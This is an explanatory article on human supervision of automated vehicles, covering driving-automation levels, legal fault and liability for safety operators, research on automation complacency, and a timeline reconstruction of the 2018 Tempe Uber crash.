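# Human supervisors of automated vehicles: automation complacency, safety culture and criminal responsibility

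## What the human supervisor does and what the law asks of a driver

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test vehicle running on Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The in-car camera showed her looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road. It also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture, the values and habits that shape how seriously a company manages safety, had contributed.

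An automated vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates by itself for some or all of a journey. Many still depend on a human supervisor, who must watch what the vehicle does and step in when it goes wrong. The work is physically easier than driving, but the supervisor has to stay ready for a failure that may not come for weeks. If a failure kills someone, prosecutors and civil courts have to divide the responsibility between the supervisor and the company behind the system. In Tempe, the operator was prosecuted and pleaded guilty to endangerment. The extent of a supervisor's duty to other people on the road depends first on what the job was, and supervisors of automated vehicles do at least five different jobs.

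### Who watches the road and who acts

Engineers sort driving automation into six levels, defined in a technical standard from SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers), *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels' official names tell a newcomer little, so it is clearer to distinguish them by who must watch the road and who must act when the system fails.

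| Level | Official name | Who must watch the road | Who must act when the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance (steering or speed) | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial automation (steering and speed) | Driver | Driver, at once |
| 3 | Conditional automation | System | Human, on request |
| 4 | High automation | System, within set conditions | System |
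| 5 | Full automation | System, wherever a human could drive | System |

The most important distinction for a supervisor is between Levels 2 and 3. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade body, writes in *Levels of Automation* that a Level 2 driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning". At Level 3 the human may stop watching but must respond to a "request to intervene", which SAE International's *Automated driving*, an early summary of the standard, defines as a notice that the person should "promptly" begin or resume driving. The later standard's term for this person is "fallback-ready user", which appears in *Level of Driving Automation*, a table from the law firm Simmons Wavelength. At Level 4 the vehicle must manage the situation even if nobody responds.

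These levels are technical descriptions and have no legal force of their own. They also describe what a system's makers designed it to do, which can differ a good deal from what it can do today. Uber was developing a system to perform the whole driving task, but the NTSB found that its design ruled out emergency braking to make an imminent crash less severe and relied on the operator to intervene. The woman in the Tempe vehicle had the duties of a Level 2 driver on the two questions above, whatever level Uber was aiming for.

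Marketing blurs the distinction further. *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (Huang, 2026) reports that carmakers are concentrating on "Level 2+" systems that mimic Level 3 performance. SAE defines no such level. A Level 2+ driver must still watch and act, so the duties are the same as at Level 2. But the better the system imitates Level 3, the less reason the driver sees to keep watching.

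### Five supervisors

If a supervisor looks away for five seconds at 45 mph, the speed at which the Uber vehicle approached the pedestrian, the vehicle travels 330 feet (about 100 metres). Whether the supervisor has done anything wrong depends on what the job requires.

For the owner of a car with a driver assistance system, the answer is usually yes. The owner sees the road through the windscreen, has a steering wheel and pedals, and must correct mistakes as soon as they appear, often without any alert. This is by far the most familiar of the five roles. It includes users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) notes requires constant human supervision despite its name. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an analyst's reading of US regulatory data, counts 950 airbag-deployment crashes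 involving Tesla's driver assistance systems from January to September 2026. The count indicates scale, but not how many of the drivers were looking away or who caused the crashes. The systems are also reaching less expensive vehicles. *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (Walford, 2026) reports that Ford plans to offer a hands-free system on an electric pickup costing $28,350. A hands-free system does not by itself release the driver from watching the road.

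A Level 3 user is not at fault for looking away from the road, even for minutes at a time, because the maker sold the car as allowing this. The user may see nothing of the road until the car issues a takeover request, and must then work out what is happening before taking control. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins an emergency stop. A user who spends the first five seconds finishing a message may have only five left to understand the traffic and take over. The user must therefore stay awake, in the seat and able to notice the request.

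Few people do this job yet. Honda and Mercedes-Benz have put small numbers of Level 3 cars on the road since 2021, and most of the news in late 2026 is about preparations. Volkswagen has a permit to test Level 3 cars on public roads in Hefei, China, but the permit does not let it sell them to customers (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans to introduce an "eyes-off" system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

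A safety operator in a test vehicle has the same view and controls as an ordinary driver, plus a display of what the system is doing and some means of switching it off. In the Uber vehicle, the operator could disengage the system with a knob. The operator must respond as immediately as a Level 2 driver, and failures are expected because the system is unfinished. The company pays the operator only to supervise, so looking away for five seconds is a lapse in the job itself. In Tempe, the system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, so a five-second glance could use up nearly all the available time. Companies still employ safety operators when they enter new places. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced in August 2026 that it would begin tests in Germany with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm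 Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

Some robotaxis have instead carried a monitor, who differs from a safety operator mainly in where they sit. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat. That person sees the road ahead about as well as a driver does, but can't reach the pedals and has to lean awkwardly to reach the steering wheel, so they rely mainly on whatever stop command the company has provided. The monitor needs to react as fast as a safety operator but has far less control over the car, so even a monitor who never looks away may be unable to prevent a crash that a safety operator could have prevented.

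This role has nearly disappeared from Austin. Tesla began removing monitors on 22 January 2026, according to Motorhead. Some time after the company wrote to Congress in March, most of its roughly 50 robotaxis still had one, according to eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*, but a count in the Miami Herald found monitors in only three of 25 tracked cars. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the fleet appeared to be running without them by 20 August. Two weeks later Tesla started carrying the public in the Cybercab, which *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as having no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so nobody aboard could take over. Motorhead lists 19 crashes with monitors aboard and 24 without. The 24 occurred over nearly two million miles up to September, but Motorhead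 gives no mileage for the monitored cars, so these figures cannot show whether monitors made the service safer.

When no supervisor rides in the car, only remote workers remain. Waymo runs or is preparing driverless service in 15 US cities, and the list is growing, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Driverless service reached the Las Vegas Strip shortly before December. All seven companies that answered Senator Markey's questions in early 2026 use remote workers. Most of these workers give remote assistance, which means advice or permission while the vehicle keeps driving itself. A Waymo agent sees live feeds from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). The agent can answer a question, such as which lane a row of cones closes,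 or propose a path, but has no steering wheel or brake.

This agent does not watch continuously either. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of agents on duty at about 70 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, and says they respond only to requests from the cars. Looking away for five seconds between requests is therefore not a lapse. Looking away during a request delays the answer, and how much that matters depends on whether the car has stopped somewhere safe. A wrong answer is the larger worry. Senator Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Waymo says the automated system can reject advice and stays in control throughout. The safety engineer Phil Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that remote workers are drivers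 "in a very real sense", even though they are not steering. The school bus case gives his view some support, because the worker's judgement seems to have decided what the car did.

Tesla goes further and permits remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes from a distance. Its operators may take over only at 2 mph or less and may then drive at up to 10 mph if the automated system grants access, according to TechSpot's *Tesla admits remote humans can sometimes take control*. At 10 mph, a car travels 73 feet during five seconds of operator inattention. The remote operator is a driver in the traditional sense but has a poorer view. Motorhead found five reports of Tesla crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving.

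### Fault, causation and liability

Legislators wrote most traffic law for a car with one driver in it. Some have since created new roles, such as the British "user-in-charge", but courts still rely mostly on older ideas about fault. These ideas are easiest to see in a case where a safety operator on a 45 mph road looks away for five seconds and the vehicle kills a pedestrian.

Ordinary negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take in the same circumstances. It is mainly a matter for civil courts, where the injured person or their family sues for money and must show that their account is more likely true than not. Spending five seconds reading a private message would very probably be negligent, but spending five seconds reading a fault warning on the system's screen might not be, because a reasonable operator may have to read it. For a Level 3 user whose car had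 issued no request to take over, looking away for five seconds would ordinarily not be negligent.

Criminal negligence requires more. Under Arizona's criminal code, which governed the Tempe case, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person failed to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and that this failure was a "gross deviation" from what a reasonable person would have perceived. A single five-second glance on a clear road is a weak basis for such a charge. The same glance is a stronger basis if it was the latest of thirty at a video, on a route where the system had already failed that week, because the conduct then departs further from ordinary care.

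A reckless operator is aware of the substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregards it, again in gross deviation from reasonable conduct. If our operator had seen the system miss a pedestrian that morning, understood that it could happen again and looked at the phone anyway, a prosecutor could argue recklessness. If the operator had simply come to trust the car, negligence would be the better description.

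Automation complacency, watching a system less closely than necessary because it seldom fails, can dull a person's sense of the risk. This helps the defence against a charge of recklessness. It may also help against a charge of criminal negligence, because if most careful people would become less attentive after enough uneventful hours, it is harder to call that inattention a gross deviation. The prosecution can answer that a trained operator has accepted a duty to stay attentive, and that picking up a phone is a choice. Both arguments seem to me to have force, and which one wins will depend heavily on the training, the equipment and the length of the shift.

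A person at fault is liable for a death only if the fault caused it. Courts first ask whether the death would have happened without the lapse. If the pedestrian had stepped out from behind a van half a second before impact, an attentive operator would have hit her too, so the five-second lapse would not have caused her death. Courts then ask whether the death was a foreseeable enough result of the lapse to attribute to the operator. One event can have several legal causes, so proof that the operator caused the death does not clear the company. The NTSB's finding of "probable cause" is separate from legal causation. The agency investigates to prevent further accidents and assigns no fault, and a federal statute keeps its reports out of evidence in civil actions for damages.

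Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's negligence in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the five-second glance was negligent, the operator's company would normally owe compensation for it. The same rule applies to robotaxi monitors and remote workers, but not to an owner driving home in a private car, who isn't driving for an employer. A company can also be negligent itself, for example by never checking that its operators watch the road, and a claimant will often allege both vicarious liability and the company's own negligence.

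A product defect claim concerns the vehicle rather than the person supervising it. The defect may be in how the maker built one item, in the design of the whole line, or in missing instructions and warnings. In the case of the glance, a claimant would argue that the designers knew people look away for five seconds at a time and still built a system that neither detected this nor braked. Uber had switched off Volvo's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them, and the NTSB found that this had removed a layer of safety. But product liability law mainly covers goods that a business sells or supplies to others, so it fits poorly with a prototype that its developer keeps and tests. A claim over a test vehicle is more likely to rest on negligence, whereas the owner of a car with driver assistance, or a pedestrian it hits, can sue the maker over the design.

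## How attention fades when automation works well

People who monitor an automated system that almost never fails tend to watch it less over time. Psychologists call this automation complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on the subject and identifies three features that definitions of it share: a person has the task of monitoring an automated system, the person checks it less often than some standard requires, and the system then performs worse, usually because the person notices a malfunction late or misses it.

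Complacency is defined here by behaviour, although the word suggests smugness. A nervous, conscientious driver is complacent in this sense if they look up less often than the car's failures require. Parasuraman and Manzey found the effect in experienced operators as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. They also found that it appears when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention, which matters a good deal when a driver has a phone in the car.

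### Related lapses

Supervisors can also miss failures for reasons other than complacency, and a remedy for one cause may not help with another. Vigilance decrement is a decline in a person's ability to detect rare signals the longer they keep watch. A safety operator who starts at 8:00 may at first spot every cyclist the system is slow to detect, but miss some by 8:45. This can happen even if her opinion of the system hasn't changed, and a break would probably help. Complacency depends more on the system's record than on time spent watching. An owner whose car has handled the same motorway merge every weekday for three months may stop checking the merging traffic, even when he is well rested and only minutes into his commute.

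Passive fatigue comes from having too little to do. Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, describe it as a state of underload, monotony and declining vigilance. A well-rested driver whose eyelids droop after forty minutes on an empty road at night has passive fatigue. An hour of steering through dense traffic can also tire him, but that is active fatigue, which automation may relieve.

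Overtrust is a mistaken belief about what the system can do. A driver who thinks her car brakes for stationary fire engines may be wide awake and watching one get closer, but still wait for the car to slow down. In deliberate distraction, the driver chooses to do something else. If he props a phone on the dashboard to watch a football match, he knows that he isn't watching the road and that he should be.

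Real cases can mix deliberate and unintended inattention. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes Adam Caplinger, a safety operator for Uber in Pittsburgh, who took a photograph at a red light on his first day alone in the car and reported himself for it. Managers later showed him dashcam video in which he kept typing on his phone while the car drove, which he did not remember doing. He took the photograph deliberately, but the typing is harder to classify. A person who does not know how often he looks away will struggle to correct it.

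### How success reduces checking

A driver who switches on a driver assistance system for the first time usually distrusts it. She watches the lane markings, looks far ahead for brake lights and keeps a foot near the pedal. Nothing goes wrong. The next day she looks at the navigation screen for a second longer, and still nothing goes wrong. Looking away gives her a little relief from a dull task, so she does it again, for longer. Each time she looks back and finds the car where it should be, the check seems to have been unnecessary.

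Manual driving quickly corrects the habit of taking one's eyes off the road, because the car drifts within seconds if the driver looks away for too long. Under automation, a glance away does harm only if the system fails during it. Suppose the system fails once every 1,000 miles and the driver looks away a tenth of the time. On average she will travel 10,000 miles, close to a year's driving for many owners, before the system fails during one of her glances. By then she has looked away thousands of times without harm, and the first correction may be a crash. Parasuraman and Manzey's model of complacency includes a loop of this kind, in which reduced checking reinforces itself as long as it has no visible bad result.

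Some of this reduction in attention is reasonable, because a system that fails once a month warrants less scrutiny than one that fails every ten minutes. Safety depends on whether attention falls faster than the failure rate, and simple arithmetic shows how it might.

An early version of a system might fail once every 100 miles. If its driver stays alert and misses only 1% of the failures, and every missed failure causes a crash, the car crashes once every 10,000 miles. If engineers then make the system ten times as reliable, it fails once every 1,000 miles. But if the driver relaxes and misses 20% of those failures, the car crashes once every 5,000 miles, twice as often as before.

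| The system fails once every | The driver misses | The car crashes once every |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 1% of failures | 10,000 miles |
| 1,000 miles | 20% of failures | 5,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 50% of failures | 20,000 miles |

The crash rate is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the driver misses. So if the system fails a tenth as often, the car is safer only if the missed share rises less than tenfold, which here means staying below 10%. The trend reverses in the last row, where the system fails only once every 10,000 miles. A driver who misses half of those failures still crashes less often than the alert driver of the first version. The crash rate is highest in between, where the system is reliable enough that the driver's attention fades but still fails often enough to need supervision.

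These percentages are invented. In real traffic most missed failures do no harm, so every distance in the last column would be longer. The comparison would stay the same if the failures were equally dangerous, but they may not be. Engineers tend to fix the common and easy failures first, and the ones left over could be stranger and harder for a person to recognise in time, which would make the second row worse.

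### Bainbridge's ironies

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this problem before anyone could buy a car that steered itself. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) dealt mainly with the control rooms of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She used "irony" to mean circumstances that produce the direct opposite of what people expected. She argued that designers see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, often with little support, and must monitor the system and take over when it fails.

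Bainbridge's discussion of monitoring drew on experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950. Mackworth had people watch a pointer step round a clock-like dial and report its occasional double jumps, and they began to miss more of them within the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. She pointed out that making operators write a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

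A plant installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the controller processes more factors than he can, and does it faster, he cannot verify its decisions as it makes them. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Similarly, the driver of a car with an assistance system usually cannot tell whether the software has detected a van ahead until the car brakes or fails to brake.

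Good automation can also hide a developing fault. Bainbridge noted that a controller may keep compensating for such a fault until it is beyond control. If a lane-keeping system steered harder and harder to offset a soft tyre, the car would feel normal to the driver until the system reached its limit and disengaged.

Bainbridge thought automation also made operators worse at taking over. Manual skill and the operator's working picture of what the process is doing both fade without use. Plant operators built up that picture by coming into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn. A takeover usually happens because something unusual has gone wrong, so it demands more skill than ordinary operation from a person who has had less practice. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful systems, with the fewest interventions, may need the greatest investment in operator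 training.

A road differs from a control panel because traffic moves, scenery changes, and a driver who is looking ahead already has some picture of the situation. These differences weaken the comparison, but the system failures that a supervisor watches for can be as rare as the signals on Mackworth's dial. Drivers also have far less time to respond than operators in most plants. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process at all. Driver assistance systems rely on the human in some situations that come close to that description.

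### Evidence from the laboratory

Bainbridge argued from general findings about attention. A decade later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested directly whether people miss more failures when automation behaves steadily. In two experiments, 40 people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, each person had to keep the aircraft on target by hand and manage its fuel. An automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions but missed some, which the person was responsible for catching.

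For some people in the experiment, the routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing its failures. Overall, they detected about 33% of the failures, compared with about 82% for people whose routine kept changing.

In the second experiment, the subjects only had to monitor. They detected failures very efficiently, whether the routine was steady or changeable. This is evidence against tiredness as the explanation for the first result, because these subjects also sat in front of the screen for half an hour. It suggests that the subjects in the first experiment had moved their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it.

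The experiment compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied, and the constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor. It therefore doesn't prove that more reliable automation makes people less attentive. Constant and high reliability tend to go together on the road, because a system that fails once in several weeks looks perfectly steady in between, but applying the result to reliable automation is still an inference. The subjects also met several failures in a session, whereas a car owner might meet one in a month, and missing a failure put none of them in danger.

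The result with a single task would be more reassuring about safety operators, whose only job is to watch, if people reliably stuck to one task. A supervisor with free hands and a phone within reach can give herself a competing task, as the Tempe operator's glances suggest.

### Evidence from driving

In 2013 Google let employees commute in its self-driving cars, with instructions to watch the road and be ready to take over in an emergency. According to Wired, they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept on the highway. Google ended the trial within weeks and decided to develop only cars that would not need a human to step in. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much less attentive they were than ordinary commuters, some of whom also text at the wheel. But clear instructions were not enough to keep them watching the road, even though they worked for the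 company that built the car.

Uber's safety operators described a similar change over a longer period. They told Wired that it had been easier to concentrate in the early "wild bronco" days, when the cars often did something alarming, and that their attention wandered more as the cars improved. This would be expected if drivers look away more often after doing so without consequence. But Uber also cut the crew from two people to one during those months, so it is unclear from the operators' accounts how much of the change came from better software and how much from working alone.

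Keeping drivers' eyes on the road does not always prevent crashes either. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable system for about 30 minutes. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed an obstacle, either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Despite the precautions, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle.

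Those 21 drivers were awake and saw what was in front of them, but the researchers believed they did not understand that they had to act. This is closer to overtrust than to complacency, as defined earlier, and looking at the road more often would not have helped them much. The test track may have raised the number, because people there may assume that nobody would let them come to harm. Still, half an hour of good performance was enough to produce the misplaced expectation, and owners of cars with driver assistance experience good performance for months.

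Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, recorded the brain activity of 23 adults who had never used an automated vehicle. Each spent 17 minutes driving a Volkswagen Golf by hand round a test track near Stuttgart, 17 minutes supervising it constantly as a Level 2 system, and 17 minutes as a Level 3 user whom the car would ask to take over if necessary. On a standard questionnaire, they rated the mental workload of the Level 3 ride about 11 points below the Level 2 ride and 14 below manual driving. They also felt sleepier in the Level 3 ride than when driving by hand, by 0.8 of a point on a nine-point scale, and their brain activity was consistent with this.

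Workload did not differ measurably between Level 2 supervision and manual driving. This is limited evidence that an obligation to watch keeps people engaged, because 17 minutes is well within Bainbridge's half hour, the drivers were new to the technology, and they had no reason yet to stop checking. The Level 3 result raises a different concern, that a drowsy user may be slow to respond when the car signals them to take over.

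A longer drive gives passive fatigue more time to develop. Cockram and colleagues had 40 people each spend 50 minutes in a Level 3 prototype on a closed track, with a trained safety driver beside them. Late in the drive, 25 of them had a two-minute spoken conversation with an AI agent, which asked questions such as whether they had noticed any wildlife near the track, while the other 15 had no conversation. The researchers concluded that the agent helped people stay vigilant, which suggests that the drowsiness is temporary and that a little stimulation can interrupt it. The study relied partly on people's ratings of their own sleepiness, and the researchers acknowledge that asking for a rating may itself wake someone up a little. They also cite earlier work in which fatigue set in after as little as 15 minutes of automated driving.

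Psychologists disagree about why attention fades during monitoring. One theory, which Cockram and colleagues adopt, is that a person's attentional capacity shrinks to fit an undemanding task, leaving too little when demand suddenly rises. A rival theory is that watching for rare failures is hard work that uses up attention. A 40-minute simulated drive, in which people watched for hazards that a partly automated car might mishandle, supports this second theory. Participants detected fewer hazards as time went on, did worse when the monitoring was more demanding, and reported high workload and stress. Giving supervisors more to do should help if the first theory is right, but make their monitoring worse if the second is.

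None of these driving studies follows the same people for months, which is roughly how long the cycle in which success leads people to check less would take in a private car. The direct evidence for that cycle still comes from the 1993 laboratory work and the accounts of people such as Uber's operators.

### Disputes over the concept

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that a missed failure does not prove that someone was checking too little. A person with several things to watch has to divide their attention. If a driver glances at the system's status display every ten seconds, and warnings appear there for three seconds at random moments, she will miss seven out of ten even if she follows her schedule perfectly. A better schedule may not exist if she needs the rest of her time to watch the road. To call her complacent, a researcher would have to show that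 she looked less often than an ideal observer would.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* took up that challenge by calculating the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant and highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than the others. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. They may have begun with a poor strategy and slowly improved it. This finding supports Moray and Inagaki, at least for the laboratory.

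A defender of the concept can reply that the definition already includes the missing standard, since it requires that a person check less often than he should. Researchers can then measure glances directly instead of inferring them from missed failures. This reply works fairly well for a Level 2 driver, for whom a long look at a phone is a lapse whether or not anything goes wrong. But if Bainbridge is right that nobody can watch effectively for much longer than half an hour, every supervisor will fail a duty to watch for three hours, and the failure would show little about any particular supervisor.

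Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, went further and attacked the concept of complacency itself as a folk model, an everyday explanation presented as science. They argued that it replaces one label with another without breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no observation could refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, repeats a short dialogue by the psychologist John Flach that illustrates the circular reasoning. One speaker asks why someone lost "situation awareness", a person's grasp of what is going on around them, and the other answers that it was complacency. Asked for proof of the complacency, the second speaker can only point back to the lost awareness.

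This circular reasoning is easy to find in discussions of crashes. If a driver hits a barrier and an investigator's only evidence of complacency is the collision, then complacency doesn't explain the collision. Dekker worries more about how such terms are used outside the laboratory. He mentions a criminal case in which the prosecution argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and had therefore been criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people. After an accident, anyone can show that the operator missed something.

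Other researchers defend terms like these as tools. In *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, De Winter (2014) suggests that the terms need not correspond to anything real in the mind, as long as researchers define them by a clear measuring procedure and the measurements help predict something. Dekker calls this "an ethical cop-out", because lawyers and investigators will treat the terms as real whatever the researchers intended.

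The charge that nothing could refute the concept of complacency looks overstated. Parasuraman and colleagues predicted a difference between steady and changeable automation, which their experiments could have failed to show. The experiment in which people had only one task showed no difference, and the researchers narrowed their claim to fit. The charge of relabelling is stronger, especially when the word is used after a crash without any measurement of what the person was doing beforehand. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed spending less effort on inferred states of mind and more on what people observably do.

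Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* that their field has treated the variability of human behaviour as a defect to train or design away, although systems mostly work because people adapt to what designers failed to foresee. Test vehicles carry a person for that reason. The argument applies less well to a supervisor asleep on the highway, whose adaptation to a dull job is the hazard, but it is still useful there. If investigators establish that a driver looked down eleven times in ten minutes, for up to four seconds at a time, after three months without a failure, rather than just calling the driver complacent, they can ask whether other drivers of the same car do the same.

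## How much time a supervisor has to intervene: the Tempe crash

Investigators had this kind of record for the Tempe crash. One camera filmed the operator, others filmed the road, and Uber's automated driving system logged what its sensors detected and what it planned to do. The NTSB used these records to build a timeline detailed enough to show how long a supervisor had to prevent the crash.

At 9:58 pm the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the northbound side of Mill Avenue, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Street lights lit the dry road. The test vehicle, a Volvo XC90, was in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, and she was crossing from its left. The vehicle carried radar, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

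| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes to "other" (unknown object), predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Changes to vehicle, predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Still vehicle, predicted to drive along the lane to the left | Looking down |
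| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes to bicycle, predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Still bicycle, predicted to ride along the lane to the left | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes to "other", partly in the car's path; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes to bicycle, fully in the car's path; recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looking down |
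| 1.0 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the operator has taken the wheel | Steers left |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had started to slow about a second and a half earlier, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

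### Why the software did not predict her path

The sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, so the failure was in how the software used the data. The software predicted an object's path from the usual goal of that type of object and the positions where the sensors had already detected it. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a lane the goal of driving along that lane.

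Software can't calculate an object's movement from a single position. If the lidar finds something 20 feet to the left of the car's path, and half a second later finds it 17 feet away, the object is moving towards the path at 6 feet per second. Without the first measurement, it could be standing still. Whenever Uber's software changed an object's classification, it discarded the earlier measurements and treated the object as new. It changed Herzberg's classification repeatedly. When it kept the same classification long enough to build up some history, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would continue along that lane. It therefore predicted no collision until she was almost in front of the car.

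Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

Uber knew that people crossed there and on similar roads. Its test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. The company trained operators for this hazard on a closed course, using motorised dummies that moved into the road, but its engineers had left the hazard out of the software. That can be a reasonable way to test an unfinished system, but only if the operators reliably catch what the software misses.

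After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the object's label changed and allowed for the possibility that someone was crossing midblock. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. According to Uber, that version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Uber's engineers already knew how the crash had happened, so this is weak evidence about how the new software would handle a different surprise, but better evidence that the sensors had collected enough information in time.

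### Why the software held back the brakes

Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency if preventing a crash required the car to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or to increase its deceleration by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over.

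Uber said it was worried about false alarms. The worry was fair, because an unfinished system sometimes detects hazards that do not exist, and a car that brakes violently for no reason on a 45 mph road may be hit from behind. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Needless braking may not have caused many of these, since human drivers get rear-ended too.

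If the danger remained after one second, the software checked whether braking within its limits would prevent the crash. If so, it braked up to those limits. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, although hard braking might have saved a life by lowering the speed of impact. As with the one-second delay, Uber seems to have chosen this design because it expected the operator to deal with real emergencies. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in such situations.

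Even without the delay, the car would have hit her before its braking reached the 0.71 g limit. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and at the permitted rate of build-up the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to go from nothing to that limit. Uber later removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an impact, and quadrupled the permitted rate of build-up. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't settle whether the original worry about false alarms was justified at 45 mph.

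### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

Uber had disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but they still worked when a person drove the car. Uber and Volvo said they did not run these alongside Uber's system because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the brake unit had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. By the time Uber resumed testing, nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking commands took priority. The conflict was real, but Uber could have resolved it before the crash by delaying its testing somewhat.

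The operator may not have known that the Volvo systems were off. Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, say in *Defendant’s Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that Uber had told its operators the systems were always active.

Volvo later simulated what its systems would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle and assuming that nobody in the car reacted. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations, braking delayed the car enough for her to walk out of its path. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

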